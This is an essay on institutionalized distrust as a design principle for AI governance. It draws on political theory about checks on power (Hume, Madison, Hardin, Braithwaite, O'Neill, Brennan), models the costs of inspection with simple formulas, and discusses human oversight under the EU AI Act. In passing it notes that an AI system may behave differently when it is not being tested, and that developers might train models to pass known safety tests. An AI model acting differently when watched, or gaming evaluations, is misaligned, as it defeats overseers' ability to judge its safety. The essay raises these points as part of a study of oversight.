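# Institutionalized distrust as a design principle for AI governance

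## Trust, distrust and the choice facing AI governance

Institutionalized distrust is the principle that institutions should work even when the people who run them are selfish or incompetent. Political theorists developed it for governments, and scholars of regulation have begun to ask whether it also suits artificial intelligence. When a company announces a new AI model and says that its own tests found the model safe, the government can help the public believe the company, for instance by endorsing a code of ethics and publishing plain explanations of how the model works. Or it can appoint inspectors who assume the statement may be false and repeat the tests, with a right to the company's records and the power to fine it. A government can do some of both, but the two policies have different aims, which conflict when the inspectors find something bad.

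### What the words mean

Trust is a relation between a person A, a person B and a task X that A trusts B to do. A patient may trust a surgeon to remove his appendix but not to do his taxes. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, the political scientist Russell Hardin (2002) called one common ground for such trust "encapsulated interest". B wants her relationship with A to continue, so she has her own reason to take A's interests seriously where X is concerned. A trusts B because he believes she has this reason.

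Having power over someone is different from trusting them. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, repeats Hardin's example of a man holding a gun to another's head. The gunman can be nearly certain of what his victim will do, and that certainty makes trust irrelevant. Regulation can involve a milder form of this coercion. If a company tests its models carefully only because an inspector might fine it, the public can rely on the company as long as the fines remain in place, but this falls short of trust in Hardin's sense.

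Trustworthiness belongs to B and consists of the qualities and incentives that make a person, company or institution deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. People may trust a fraud and not an honest firm. In their introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), Cook, Levi and Hardin count the move from studying trust to studying trustworthiness among the main results of a long research programme at the Russell Sage Foundation, an American funder of social science. Their reason is that trust cannot be good where nobody has earned it.

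Distrust is more than the absence of trust. Someone who distrusts a company expects that it may act against her interests or fail through incompetence, whereas someone who has never heard of the company neither trusts nor distrusts it. In *Trust, Distrust, and in Between*, Ullmann-Margalit (2001) holds that people can correctly speak of distrusting an institution, but misuse the word when they speak of "trusting" one. This asymmetry matters when discussing governments and large firms.

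So far we have treated distrust as a feeling, but it can also be a rule. Suppose a bank requires two employees to open the vault together. The rule applies even to a well-liked cashier who has worked there for thirty years, and the manager who enforces it may trust her completely. The bank has institutionalized distrust even though nobody there feels any, because the check happens routinely, whatever anyone thinks of the cashier. In a town with no auditor, where nobody has the right to see the accounts, residents may all be convinced that the mayor steals, but their distrust doesn't protect them.

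Cook, Levi and Hardin favour "institutionalized distrust of government" but warn that deep and widespread distrust among citizens can undermine a state's institutions and people's willingness to cooperate. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997), the sociologist Piotr Sztompka even argues that democracies produce trust by institutionalizing distrust, especially when they use the resulting checks sparingly.

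### Who is B?

In AI governance, B can be the AI system, the developer that trains and releases it, or an overseer who checks them. Overseers include an official who reviews a model's recommendations before acting on them, a third-party auditor from outside both the developer and the state, and a regulator who enforces the rules. Each overseer is also another party that may be lazy, mistaken or too friendly with the company.

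People who discuss "trust in AI" often don't specify who or what is to be trusted. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separates the trustworthiness of the algorithm, the people who use it and the institutions that regulate it, but doesn't give the developer a separate level. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, thinks the vocabulary of "trustworthy AI" encourages people to leave the developer out. She points out that earlier debates about privacy and online platforms were about trust in companies, which have a legal identity and can have duties. Policymakers now speak as though the software itself could earn trust. Auditors and testers then measure how the system performs, and the company's power over markets and politics gets overlooked.

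An example in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) shows why the difference matters. A health insurer raises a woman's premium using a system that estimates her risk of future illness. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every relevant requirement. She distrusts the arrangement, and Paaßen and colleagues think she may be right to, partly because the insurer earns more when it overestimates her risk. She could accept that the software is accurate and still distrust the insurer, because certification doesn't change the insurer's incentive.

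### The case for raising public trust

The public-trust approach treats people's trust in AI as a policy goal, usually because policymakers expect trust to increase use. The European Union has made this argument in several documents. The *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), a panel convened by the European Commission, said that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". After receiving more than 500 public comments, the group published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). These guidelines define a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it, including human oversight, technical safety, transparency and accountability. The Commission's 2020 White Paper called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. The AI Act, the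 EU's general law on AI, also links trustworthiness to uptake. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, one purpose of the law is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European documents do more than promote AI. The expert group wanted systems that deserve trust, and its accountability requirement includes audits and a way for people to obtain redress. The AI Act adds binding duties of oversight and, according to The Digital Constitutionalist's *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026), contains no explicit policy goal about human trust. The documents therefore mix the two approaches. Public trust appears mainly in their reason for acting, which is that people will trust AI, and then use it, if it is made trustworthy.

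Both steps in that argument are open to doubt. Paaßen and colleagues ask whether people do trust systems that meet such requirements, and whether they should. The assessment list that the expert group issued in 2020 also lets developers judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), found no definition of trust in the EU's regulatory framework and thought the result slightly circular, since AI seems to count as trustworthy because the EU has dealt with it.

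Bareis gives an economic reason for governments to care whether people trust AI. Someone who trusts can give up control and spend the effort elsewhere, while distrust has the opposite effect. Once distrust becomes endemic, everyone loses, because people reject useful applications and boycott the firms that supply them, money is wasted, and citizens begin to doubt that their government can regulate anything. He also sees a benefit in distrust, since wary citizens act as a watchdog and point out badly built systems or regulators under an industry's influence.

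The strength of the cost argument depends on the system in question. Maggetti's table crosses trust with trustworthiness, and two of its four combinations are mistakes. People may distrust a system that deserves their trust, as when a hospital rejects a tool that would have found tumours. They may also trust a system that does not deserve it, which leaves errors and abuses unchecked. A campaign to raise trust corrects the first mistake but causes the second, and nobody can tell which it is doing without knowing how trustworthy the system is.

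The argument is also limited because the harms Bareis lists come from public suspicion. Inspection costs money and causes delay, but routine inspection need not make anybody suspicious, just as the two-person rule at the vault does not. Evidence that public distrust is harmful therefore gives a government little basis for estimating the expense and delay of inspection.

### Assurance in place of explanation

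*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that most people are subject to AI rather than users of it in any meaningful sense. It disputes a common assumption in research on trust in AI, that people distrust what they do not understand and that the remedy is to explain how the systems work. When a bank's software turns down a woman's loan application, she may not know that software was involved. If she does know, she cannot judge its quality, and she has no practical way to avoid lenders that use such software. The usual model of trust, in which a person forms a belief about the other party, decides to accept the risk and then acts, does not fit her situation at any step.

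She can, however, form a view of the rules and powers that surround AI as a whole, which Knowles and Richards call "AI-as-an-institution". They borrow the sociologist Anthony Giddens's idea that an institution depends on a shared language, on norms maintained by visible sanctions, and on people with the power to enforce those norms. They found all of these badly underdeveloped in AI. Companies had published many statements of principle, but it was hard to say what would count as breaking one or who would impose a penalty. On this reading, public distrust is a fairly sensible response to missing safeguards, and teaching people about machine learning will not remove it.

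As a remedy, Knowles and Richards would first have developers document their systems for outside auditors with the expertise to judge them and the authority to act. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law, and the people in charge would announce when they had withdrawn a harmful system. Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary people could use this documentation as they would a nutrition label, and do not think they need to. They even suggest that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that citizens must vet the model themselves.

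Knowles and Richards take a middle position, aiming for public trust through institutionalized distrust. They built their theoretical argument from sociology and did not test it on people. Their boldest claim, the one about explanations, has a little support. Maggetti cites an experiment on AI-assisted policymaking in which very detailed information about the system sometimes confused people and backfired.

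A harder problem is that the public responds, on this account, to safeguards it can see. Citizens can see a certificate but cannot easily tell how strict the examination behind it was. Knowles and Richards count a clutter of self-awarded certificates and the concealment of failures among the things that damage trust. But that damage depends on somebody finding out, and until then a company or government may find it cheaper to look supervised than to be supervised.

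### Manufactured trust

Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, the text for a panel at a political science conference, complain that studies of citizens' attitudes to AI offer many ways to raise trust, often with no regard to whether the systems deserve it. They warn that raising trust regardless of how well a system performs could produce "manufactured trust", meaning inflated trust that does not reflect the system's underlying quality. Busuioc and Maggetti make the same complaint in *AI Governance and (Dis)Trust* and add that public bodies have already relied on plenty of AI that failed. Both texts call for "healthy skepticism", but concede that unconditional distrust of AI in the public sector may damage the legitimacy and effectiveness of government.

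The complaint clearly applies to research that treats public acceptance as the goal to maximize, but it applies less well to the EU's guidelines, which are mostly about the quality of systems. Maggetti and Busuioc are warning about where a policy leads; they do not name a government that tried to inflate trust in a system it knew to be poor.

Still, they have identified where the two approaches diverge. Suppose inspectors discover a serious flaw a week before a model's release. If they publish it, trust in the company will fall, and perhaps trust in AI generally. An official whose goal is to keep trust high therefore has a reason to stay quiet or soften the wording, while one whose task is to catch false safety claims has to publish. Maggetti's own ideal is "watchful trust", in which people trust and keep checking. *Regulation and Trust* (Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest, 2026) also reports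 that trust and regulation often complement or even reinforce each other. But a government that wants both must still decide which takes priority when publishing a flaw would reduce trust.

### What the evidence can settle

The case for building AI governance on distrust depends on several claims that need different kinds of evidence. One is that nobody should take a developer's word for the safety of its models. Political theory explains why power needs checking whatever the character of those who hold it, but the theorists had ministers and judges in mind, so applying their reasoning to companies and software needs a separate argument. The record of AI developers is more direct evidence, because it can show whether companies kept their promises when nobody could force them to. However, there are few such companies, and there is no second AI industry under stricter rules to compare them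 with. Evidence about the AI systems themselves comes from tests and incidents. A test can prove that a system is able to deceive its users, but a clean result is weaker evidence that it won't, because the system may behave differently when it is not being tested.

Another claim is that checks work. The text of a law is weak evidence for this, because it shows who may demand which documents but not whether anyone will read them. Formal models can show when a developer gains by being careful and when checking is worthwhile, but only for the payoffs the modeller has assumed. Studies of auditors in older industries examine decisions with real money at stake. They can show, for example, whether auditors report honestly on the firms that pay them, but it is uncertain how far AI resembles those industries.

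Checks might also do harm. Penalties and controls can weaken a person's own motive to behave well, an effect economists call crowding out. Controlled experiments are the best way to detect this effect because experimenters randomly choose who faces these measures. Such experiments can also show whether human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. However, the participants usually play for small sums and do not run AI companies, so the results may not apply to people who do.

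Surveys can test Knowles and Richards's view by asking people whether an inspectorate with real powers reassures them more than an explanation does, but the answers will not show whether people are right to feel reassured.

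## The argument from political theory

In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose that every office-holder was a knave who cared only about his own interests. He did not believe this about people in general, and he remarked how strange it was that a maxim should be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this partly by arguing that honour restrains people better when they act alone than in a group, because members of a party can count on each other's approval for whatever helps the party. A parliament of fairly decent people may therefore do things that most of its members would be ashamed to do on their own.

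*Liberal Distrust* (Hardin, 2002) interprets this knave principle as risk aversion, not misanthropy. That reading makes sense for constitutions because they outlast the people who write them. If the drafters give a minister unchecked power because he is honest, a dishonest successor will inherit that power. Jeremy Bentham was blunter in *Political Tactics*, a manual for legislatures that he drafted around the start of the French Revolution. He agreed with critics that publishing a parliament's proceedings was a system of distrust, but replied that every good political institution rests on distrust, since nobody deserves it more than people with great power and great temptations to abuse it.

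Some economists have taken Hume more literally. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, describes how public choice theory, which models politicians as self-interested, took up Hume's sentence. The theory began as a reply to economists who gave policy advice as though to a "benevolent despot". Its proponents argued that if selfishness makes markets fail, nobody may assume that the officials who correct markets are selfless. Brennan had defended this approach but came to prefer Alexander Hamilton's view that assuming everyone is corrupt is nearly as bad a mistake as assuming everyone is upright. He points to laboratory experiments in which between a third and a half of subjects cooperated when selfishness would have paid better.

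Brennan notes that a post with power over others attracts selfish people for the same reason that the public wants an unselfish person in it, and that selfish candidates will pretend to be unselfish. The knave principle can therefore rest on the claim that some office-holders are honest, some are not, and nobody can reliably tell them apart in advance, which is more believable than the claim that everyone is selfish.

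### Setting officials against each other

Even if we accept Hume's maxim, we still need a way to check knaves when the checkers may be knaves too. James Madison's solution was to divide power among branches whose members would want to stop each other. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788, in one of the *Federalist* essays defending the proposed US Constitution. A president who vetoes a bill may only want to protect the powers of his office, and a senator who opposes the president's nominee may only want attention, but each still limits what the other can do. This works only if each branch has the legal power to resist the others and its members gain by resisting. When the president's party also controls Congress, the majority there may gain more by helping him.

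Pettit (2020), in *A republican dispersion of powers*, traces the idea of divided power to Rome, where two consuls shared the highest office and popular assemblies voted on the Senate's proposals. A modern constitution can separate judges from legislators, make two chambers share the power to pass laws, or give a task to a fairly independent agency such as a central bank or an inspectorate. Citizens add another check when they vote, sue, publish or protest. Dividing power can also make government slow. Pettit prefers Australia's parliamentary system to the American one, and describes how US legislators with separate local interests can make it hard to pass or repeal a law.

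The republican tradition that Pettit defends also has a reason for checks that does not depend on anyone being a knave. On this view, a person with a master is unfree even if the master is kind, because she makes her own choices only as long as he lets her, so checks on the powerful would be worth having even if the public knew that everyone in office was good. Hume's argument would give no reason for checks in that case, because there would be no risk to guard against.

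### The cost of trusting the wrong people

In his chapter *Do we want trust in government?*, first printed in 1999, Hardin separates two ideas that people often confuse. The first, which he traces to Thomas Hobbes, is that people need a government to deal safely with each other. Almost everyone except anarchists accepts this. Hardin is much more doubtful about the second idea, that citizens might trust the government itself.

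Hardin favors distrust partly because he thinks it does far less harm than misplaced trust. A government that citizens wrongly trust may imprison them, seize their property or start a ruinous war, while wrongly distrusting a good government means paying for courts, audits and elections that turn out to have been unnecessary.

Hardin also thinks citizens rarely know enough about officials to justify trusting them. A tax inspector has never heard of most taxpayers, and they know nothing about her, so they cannot tell whether it is in her interest to take theirs into account. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, he therefore called trust in government "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies.

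Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, quotes and rejects this claim. He distinguishes predictive trust, which is relying on someone because one expects him to perform, from affective trust, which adds the belief that he ought to perform because one is relying on him. A lender who expects repayment only because the borrower fears the consequences of defaulting has predictive trust, though Hardin would not call this trust at all. Faulkner agrees that affective trust is out of place with officials. An official should decide on the facts of the case, and she would be corrupt if she did something for a citizen merely because that citizen was counting on her. That leaves predictive trust, and citizens can predict an official's conduct without working out her interests.

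The dispute is therefore smaller in practice than it looks, because courts and penalties are among the things that make officials predictable. Faulkner has shown that Hardin's "impossible" depends on a narrow definition of trust, but not that citizens can do without checks. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, similarly argues that trust in government may be overrated but that calling it impossible or unnecessary goes too far. He was replying to Hardin (2013), who suggested in *Government without trust* that falling trust may not signal serious trouble, since governments now have a smaller role in the economy and citizens have less need to trust them. That explanation would do little to reassure a government that was about to start inspecting AI.

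### A reconstruction in numbers

Hardin does not write his argument as a formula, but the following reconstruction shows what it depends on. Let p be the chance that an agent is trustworthy, and L the loss if it is not and betrays the people who rely on it. Without checks, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Checks cost c and prevent a share d of the loss, either by catching a betrayal in time or by deterring it. The expected loss with checks is then (1 − d)(1 − p)L, plus the cost c. Checking is worthwhile when

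d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose a regulator is 95% sure that a developer tests its models honestly. Dishonest testing would lead to $10 billion of harm, and an inspection costing $50 million would prevent 30% of it. The inspection would then prevent an expected $150 million of harm (0.3 × 0.05 × $10 billion), three times its cost. The regulator would have to be more than 98% sure of the developer's honesty to justify skipping the inspection. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how the result changes with different ones.

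| Case | p | L | d | c | d(1 − p)L | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | $10bn | 0.30 | $50m | $150m | Yes |
| More trustworthy developer | 0.99 | $10bn | 0.30 | $50m | $30m | No |
| Ineffective inspection | 0.95 | $10bn | 0.05 | $50m | $25m | No |
| Very costly inspection | 0.95 | $10bn | 0.30 | $400m | $150m | No |
| Smaller possible harm | 0.95 | $1bn | 0.30 | $50m | $15m | No |
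| Certain knave | 0 | $10bn | 0.30 | $50m | $3bn | Yes |

The last row is Hume's maxim taken literally. It would justify spending up to $3 billion on the inspection, twenty times as much as the regulator's real beliefs support. Hardin's risk-averse reading falls in between. A cautious regulator gives a catastrophe, especially an irreversible one, more weight than its probability alone would justify, but she does not have to pretend that p is zero.

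The case for checking fails when inspectors can't find much or cost too much. The cost, c, includes salaries and any benefit lost to delay, such as when an inspection holds up a model that would have helped doctors. Political theorists wrote mostly about p and L. No theory of human nature can establish d, which depends on whether an inspector can find a dangerous flaw in an AI model.

The formula also assumes that checking does not change p, the chance that the developer is trustworthy. The economist Bruno Frey objects that checking can lower p through crowding out. If inspection lowered p from 95% to 90%, the expected loss with inspection would be 0.7 × 0.1 × $10 billion plus the $50 million cost, or $750 million, compared with $500 million without it. A fall from 95% to about 93.6% would be enough to eliminate the gain from inspection.

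Hardin thinks the asymmetry usually reverses between individuals, so that trusting too little does more harm than trusting too much. Someone who trusts a new neighbour too readily may lose a ladder, but someone who trusts no neighbours loses years of favours and company, and never finds out that she was wrong about them. One likely reason is that people who distrust a neighbour tend to avoid him, and so give up whatever they would have gained, whereas citizens who distrust their government still use its roads while they check it. AI companies resemble governments in this respect as long as people can keep using a model while inspectors examine it. Distrust does more harm when an inspection delays a release, because people can't use the model in the meantime.

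### Distrustful institutions, trusting people

Braithwaite (1998), in *Institutionalizing Distrust, Enculturating Trust*, argues for building distrust deep into institutions so that people can trust each other more freely in daily life. Distrust damages friendships and workplaces, but the more people trust, the more chances others have to abuse that trust. The two-person rule at the bank vault is a small example of his approach, since the colleagues who follow it can still get on well.

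Cook, Hardin and Levi argue in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005) that an employer who can monitor an employee's work can give her a great deal of responsibility without trusting her. They even think a lack of trust often helps cooperation, because it leads people to set up institutions that reduce their risks.

Sztompka's first paradox is the same idea applied to whole societies. In his theory, how much people trust depends partly on the culture around them, and democracy encourages a trusting culture by institutionalizing distrust, which makes public life more transparent, stable and accountable. An election, for example, lets voters remove a government they have come to think badly of, which makes it safer to put one in office.

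It is hard to say how far this is true. Faulkner mentions surveys in which people trust strangers more in countries with well-functioning institutions, but trusting people may build better institutions, so the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. He also notes that Americans' trust in each other has fallen since the 1970s. The Constitution's main checks were in place the whole time, so they cannot be enough to keep trust up. Ahrens, in a University of Chicago dissertation on *The Federalist*, suspects that distrust can spread beyond the institutions meant to contain it. Under a two-party system, supporters of the losing party may come to distrust the other party's voters as well as its politicians.

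According to Sztompka's second paradox, built-in distrust does most for a culture of trust when it stays in the background as insurance and people use it only after a significant breach. The legal scholar Johann Laux has since applied Sztompka's work to the human oversight of AI. The advice to use distrust sparingly is more defensible for penalties than for inspections, where it could excuse an inspectorate that never inspects. Inspectors can routinely examine every developer and still fine very few. But an absence of fines could mean either that companies are behaving well or that the regulator isn't looking. To tell which, someone has to see what the inspectors did.

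### The enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which he developed with Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), is a plan for rationing punishment in this way. The regulator starts at the wide base, with persuasion. If the company does not respond, she moves up to a warning, then a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the narrow top she suspends or revokes its licence. She moves down again when the company reforms. Most cases should end near the base, where enforcement takes few resources, because everyone can see how far the regulator can escalate. In a passage that Faulkner quotes, Braithwaite describes the approach as "Trust first", combined with a clear readiness to escalate when someone abuses that trust. Faulkner compares it to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and retaliating against anyone who doesn't.

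If the pyramid were applied to AI, a developer that reported a security incident late might get a phone call the first time, a formal notice the second and a fine the third. That seems reasonable for late reports, but the pyramid is much less suitable where the first offence could be a catastrophe, because escalating after irreparable harm would be too late. For such risks, the regulator would need to start higher up, for instance by requiring approval before release.

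The threat at the top of the pyramid also has to be believable. A government that runs its own offices on a company's models may be unwilling to shut that company down, and the company will know it. The regulator's early, friendly conversations would then be much less persuasive.

In *On Speaking Softly and Carrying Big Sticks* (1997), Braithwaite extended the separation of powers from the state to private companies. For example, a drug manufacturer could let its head of quality control stop a batch and require the chief executive to put any decision to overrule her in writing. An AI developer could give its head of safety testing a similar power over releases. As with Madison's branches, the arrangement depends on incentives. Managers have good reason not to use this power if the chief executive sets their pay and can dismiss them.

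### From ministers to AI companies

The liberals on whom Hardin drew feared government, especially its power over commerce, and wanted to protect merchants from it. His book *Trust* treats distrust of government as characteristic of both Hume and Madison. Anyone who uses this tradition to argue for inspecting AI companies is directing its distrust at a group the liberals wanted to protect and proposing new powers for the government they feared.

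Their fear applies to AI regulators too. An official who decides which models a company may release could favour a large firm over its smaller rivals, leak trade secrets, or press developers to make their models say what the government likes. These dangers belong in the calculation. Let q be the chance that the regulator is trustworthy and M the loss if she abuses her powers. Inspection is then worthwhile only when

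d(1 − p)L > c + (1 − q)M

In the starting case the inspection was worth $150 million and cost $50 million. If there is a 2% chance that the regulator will do $4 billion of damage, the right-hand side comes to $130 million and the inspection is still just worthwhile. If she could do $6 billion of damage, it comes to $170 million and the inspection no longer is. It may be sensible to give her narrower powers, or to let companies appeal to a court, before giving up on inspection. Either would reduce M, though it might also reduce d.

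Companies also differ from states in ways that weaken the case for checking them. A state has a monopoly on force in its territory and most people cannot easily leave it, whereas a dissatisfied customer can go to another developer. On Hardin's own account of trust, a developer that wants to keep its customers has some reason to care about their interests, at least where those customers would notice a fault.

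But many of the people AI affects are not customers, as Knowles and Richards argued. A rejected loan applicant is in much the same position as Hardin's citizen facing a distant official, because the developer that supplied the bank's software gains nothing by keeping her happy. The argument from political theory therefore applies most strongly to harms that fall on outsiders, or that customers would not detect before it was too late. It gives less support to inspecting for faults that customers can easily notice themselves, such as a chatbot's dull prose.

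The republican argument needs less adjustment, because a master does not have to be a state. Pettit writes mainly about public power, but if a person is unfree whenever she depends on someone's goodwill, it makes little difference whether she depends on a minister or a chief executive. It is harder to decide when a company has this kind of power. Most people could give up a writing assistant without much trouble, but if every employer in a city screened applicants with the same model, a job-seeker there could not avoid it.

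The argument is harder to extend to AI systems themselves, because Hume's maxim concerns self-interest and it is unclear whether an AI system has interests. However, distrust also covers incompetence, and a system can fail people even if it has no interests.

### Who guards the guardians?

If nobody should take a developer's word that its models are safe, it is hard to see why anyone should take an inspector's word. A second inspector could check the first, but then somebody has to check the second. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, drawn from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) thinks this old problem has no complete answer, because every guarantee depends on somebody and so even elaborate safeguards rest on trust in the end.

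Brennan answers that guardians can be useful even when some of them are corrupt. He begins with a game for two players. The first can refuse to deal, which leaves both with 0, or trust the second. The second can then keep the bargain, which gives them 2 each, or cheat, which gives the second player 3 and the first −1. A selfish second player cheats, so a first player who expects this refuses to deal, and both miss out on the gain from a kept bargain. If a proportion P of people are honest whatever the temptation, trusting a stranger gains the first player 3P − 1 on average, so it is worth the risk only if more than a third of people are honest.

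Next he adds adjudicators, picked at random from the same population, so they are no more honest than anyone else. A cheated player may call one in. An honest adjudicator makes the cheat hand over his 3, which leaves the victim with 2 and the cheat with nothing. A corrupt adjudicator decides at random and takes X from the victim and another amount from the cheat. The victim will risk going to court if P, the share of honest people, is greater than (2X − 3)/(2X + 3). When a corrupt adjudicator can take 8.5 from the victim, at least 70% of people have to be honest. When she can take 3.5 the figure is 40%, and at 2 it is about 14%.

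Above that threshold, even a selfish second player keeps the bargain. If he cheats, the victim will go to court, and the cheater can expect to end up with less than 2. So everyone makes bargains and keeps them, and the adjudicators never hear a case. To stop corrupt adjudicators from taking so much that victims stay away, Brennan adds an appeal to another randomly chosen adjudicator. The first adjudicator must then limit what she takes, perhaps to a third of what is available, or the parties will appeal and she will lose the money.

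Brennan admits two problems he cannot solve. He assumes that honest people stay honest however large the temptation, but an adjudicator faces larger temptations than an ordinary trader. He also allows adjudicators to act only when a player calls them in, but somebody has to enforce that limit, which brings back the original question. He replies that some arrangements demand less virtue than others, and that virtue is worth economizing on even if it isn't infinitely scarce.

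Applying the game to AI raises further difficulties. Brennan's victim knows at once that someone has cheated him, but people harmed by a hidden flaw in a model may never find out. An overseer who waits for complaints will therefore miss many cases. An overseer who can search a company's records on her own initiative will find more, but she no longer meets Brennan's condition.

Brennan's corrupt adjudicators also rob both sides, whereas a corrupt AI regulator would more likely favour the company, which may offer her a job later. Suppose instead that a corrupt adjudicator always lets the cheat keep his 3. Even if every victim complains, cheating now brings 3(1 − P) on average, and a selfish player keeps the bargain only if more than a third of adjudicators are honest. Brennan's result survives, but the small honest minority that was enough when corrupt adjudicators could take only 2 is no longer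 enough when they all favour the cheat.

Braithwaite proposes arranging the guardians in a circle instead of a ladder. On a ladder, each guardian answers to the one above, and a corrupt person at the top can spoil everything below. In a circle, guardians watch one another, so there is no final guardian whom everyone has to trust. Auditors could examine an AI developer, a regulator could examine the auditors, courts could overrule the regulator, and the developer's staff or journalists could expose any of them.

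How well this works depends on how independent the overseers are. If three overseers each miss a dangerous flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in fewer than 3% of cases. If they all rely on test results supplied by the developer, they may miss the same flaws, and the chance that all three miss one may stay close to 30%. Adding a fourth overseer who relies on the same results would help very little.

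### When checking damages the work

O'Neill's other objection is that heavy accountability can damage the performance it is meant to check. She was writing about British public services, where governments had imposed targets, league tables and detailed record-keeping. She says police procedures for preparing cases had become so demanding that fewer criminals came to court. Schools had a reason to choose the examination board with the easiest papers, and hospitals to favour the treatments that shortened waiting lists fastest. Officials had picked indicators that were easy to measure, and professionals responded sensibly to the incentives those indicators created.

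In the formula, this raises c and lowers d, and d could even become negative if the checks made the work worse. Something similar could easily happen in AI, where a developer that knows which safety tests the regulator will run has a reason to train its models to pass them, whether or not the models become safer in use.

Faulkner offers a psychological explanation for some of the damage. If a shopkeeper trusts a friend with the till and then switches on a camera, he has better grounds for predicting that the money will be there, but the friend will take the camera as a sign of distrust. Faulkner thinks people like to be treated as agents who respond to reasons, and may behave worse when they are treated as knaves. He cites a study of Australian nursing-home regulation by Braithwaite and Toni Makkai. By his account, new standards for the quality of care got in the way of the care they were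 supposed to ensure.

Another piece of O'Neill's evidence is weaker. She argues that if the new accountability worked, public trust should have recovered, but reports of mistrust grew instead. Yet she says in the same lectures that polls are a poor guide to whether people really trust, since they go on using the hospitals and calling the police they claim to mistrust. She also judges the reforms by their promise to restore trust. Institutionalized distrust carries no such promise, so it should be judged by whether hospitals treat patients better or companies release fewer dangerous models.

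Her professionals also differ from the staff of an AI company. Teachers and nurses have aims of their own, which targets can push aside. Many people at AI companies care about safety, but they work for managers who must also think about revenue and competitors. An outside requirement might strengthen their position, because safety researchers who want to delay a release could then cite the law instead of relying on their managers' patience. The objection has more force against rules that dictate how researchers do their daily work.

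O'Neill argues for "intelligent accountability", in which institutions keep some room to govern themselves and explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence. She would rely less on standard indicators and, unlike Bentham, less on publicity. She warns that people may be less truthful when they know the public will read everything they write, and that large amounts of information nobody can assess do little to expose lies. For AI, her argument supports Knowles and Richards's preference for expert auditors over documents written for the public.

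Expert auditing is expensive. Auditors would have to understand how developers train and test models, and would need enough time to question staff and repeat some of the tests. Many people who could do this already work for the developers or could earn more there. A government that pays enough to attract them raises c. If they expect to return to the developers, they may also be less willing to report what they find.

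## Proposals and laws that build distrust into AI governance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The rule reflects distrust of machines, which may make mistakes that a person would notice. While the Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Johann Laux proposed extending this distrust to the people overseeing the systems, who may not understand them or may have reasons not to look closely. In that case the rule could even do harm, because others might rely on a check that doesn't work. Laux cites research suggesting that people initially trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved.

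### Deciding and reviewing

Laux divides overseers by whether they could have changed the original decision. A radiologist who reads the output of diagnostic software and then decides whether a patient needs a biopsy is a first-degree overseer, because she could have changed the decision. An auditor who reviews the hospital's records six months later is a second-degree overseer, who can get a mistake corrected only after the decision has taken effect.

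The division is less clear when software decides alone. An engineer who sets the score at which a bank's system blocks a card payment influences every later decision without reviewing any. Laux would therefore give developers some oversight duties, case by case, especially for systems that keep changing after release.

Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have bad incentives. The radiologist may defer too readily to the software (automation bias) or reject good advice because it came from a machine. She may also have only four minutes per scan and nothing to gain by disagreeing. The auditor may not know enough statistics to notice that the software works worse for women, or she may want the hospital to hire her again next year. These failings need different remedies. More training won't help a radiologist who has no time, and replacing the auditor is pointless if her successor knows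 no more statistics.

### Six principles in one hospital

Laux uses six principles to summarize Sztompka's account of how democracies institutionalize distrust. Suppose a hospital buys software that looks for lung tumours on scans. A radiologist makes each diagnosis, and an outside firm audits the arrangement every year.

The principle of justification would require the hospital to explain in writing why it wants the software and what the radiologist is supposed to add. Laux follows the scholar Ben Green in asking for evidence that she can add it. The hospital could give its radiologists old scans whose diagnoses it already knows, together with the software's answers. If the software misses 10 tumours in every 100 and the radiologists find only 2 of those 10, the human check raises detection from 90% to 92%. That may still be worth having, but the hospital could no longer imply that a doctor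 catches whatever the software misses. Laux warns that such tests work better for safety than for values like fairness, where people disagree about what a good result is.

Under periodical mandates, an auditing firm's contract would end after, say, three years, and another firm would take over. Because the first firm could not win the contract again, it would have less reason to be lenient.

Collective decisions protect against bad motives because several people are harder to corrupt than one, which is Braithwaite's explanation for juries. They can also improve accuracy, though Laux thinks two people are almost always too few for that. For example, suppose each radiologist spots 70% of tumours, wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, and makes mistakes independently. If the hospital acts whenever either of two radiologists flags a tumour, it catches 91% of tumours but also wrongly flags 19%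 of healthy patients. If both must agree, false alarms fall to 1%, but the hospital catches only 49% of tumours. A majority vote of three catches 78% with about 3% false alarms, which is better than a single radiologist on both measures. The gain shrinks if all three have seen the same misleading output from the software. Groups can also amplify their members' errors, so Laux wants careful rules for how they discuss and vote.

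The limited competence of institutions refers to their legal powers, not their skill. The auditing firm might have the right to inspect and report, while a separate regulator decides which firms may audit and a court hears appeals. Laux expects other institutions to defer to whichever overseer seems most technically capable, which would let that overseer gradually gain powers that nobody meant it to have. He prefers several overseers with similar skills, perhaps competing.

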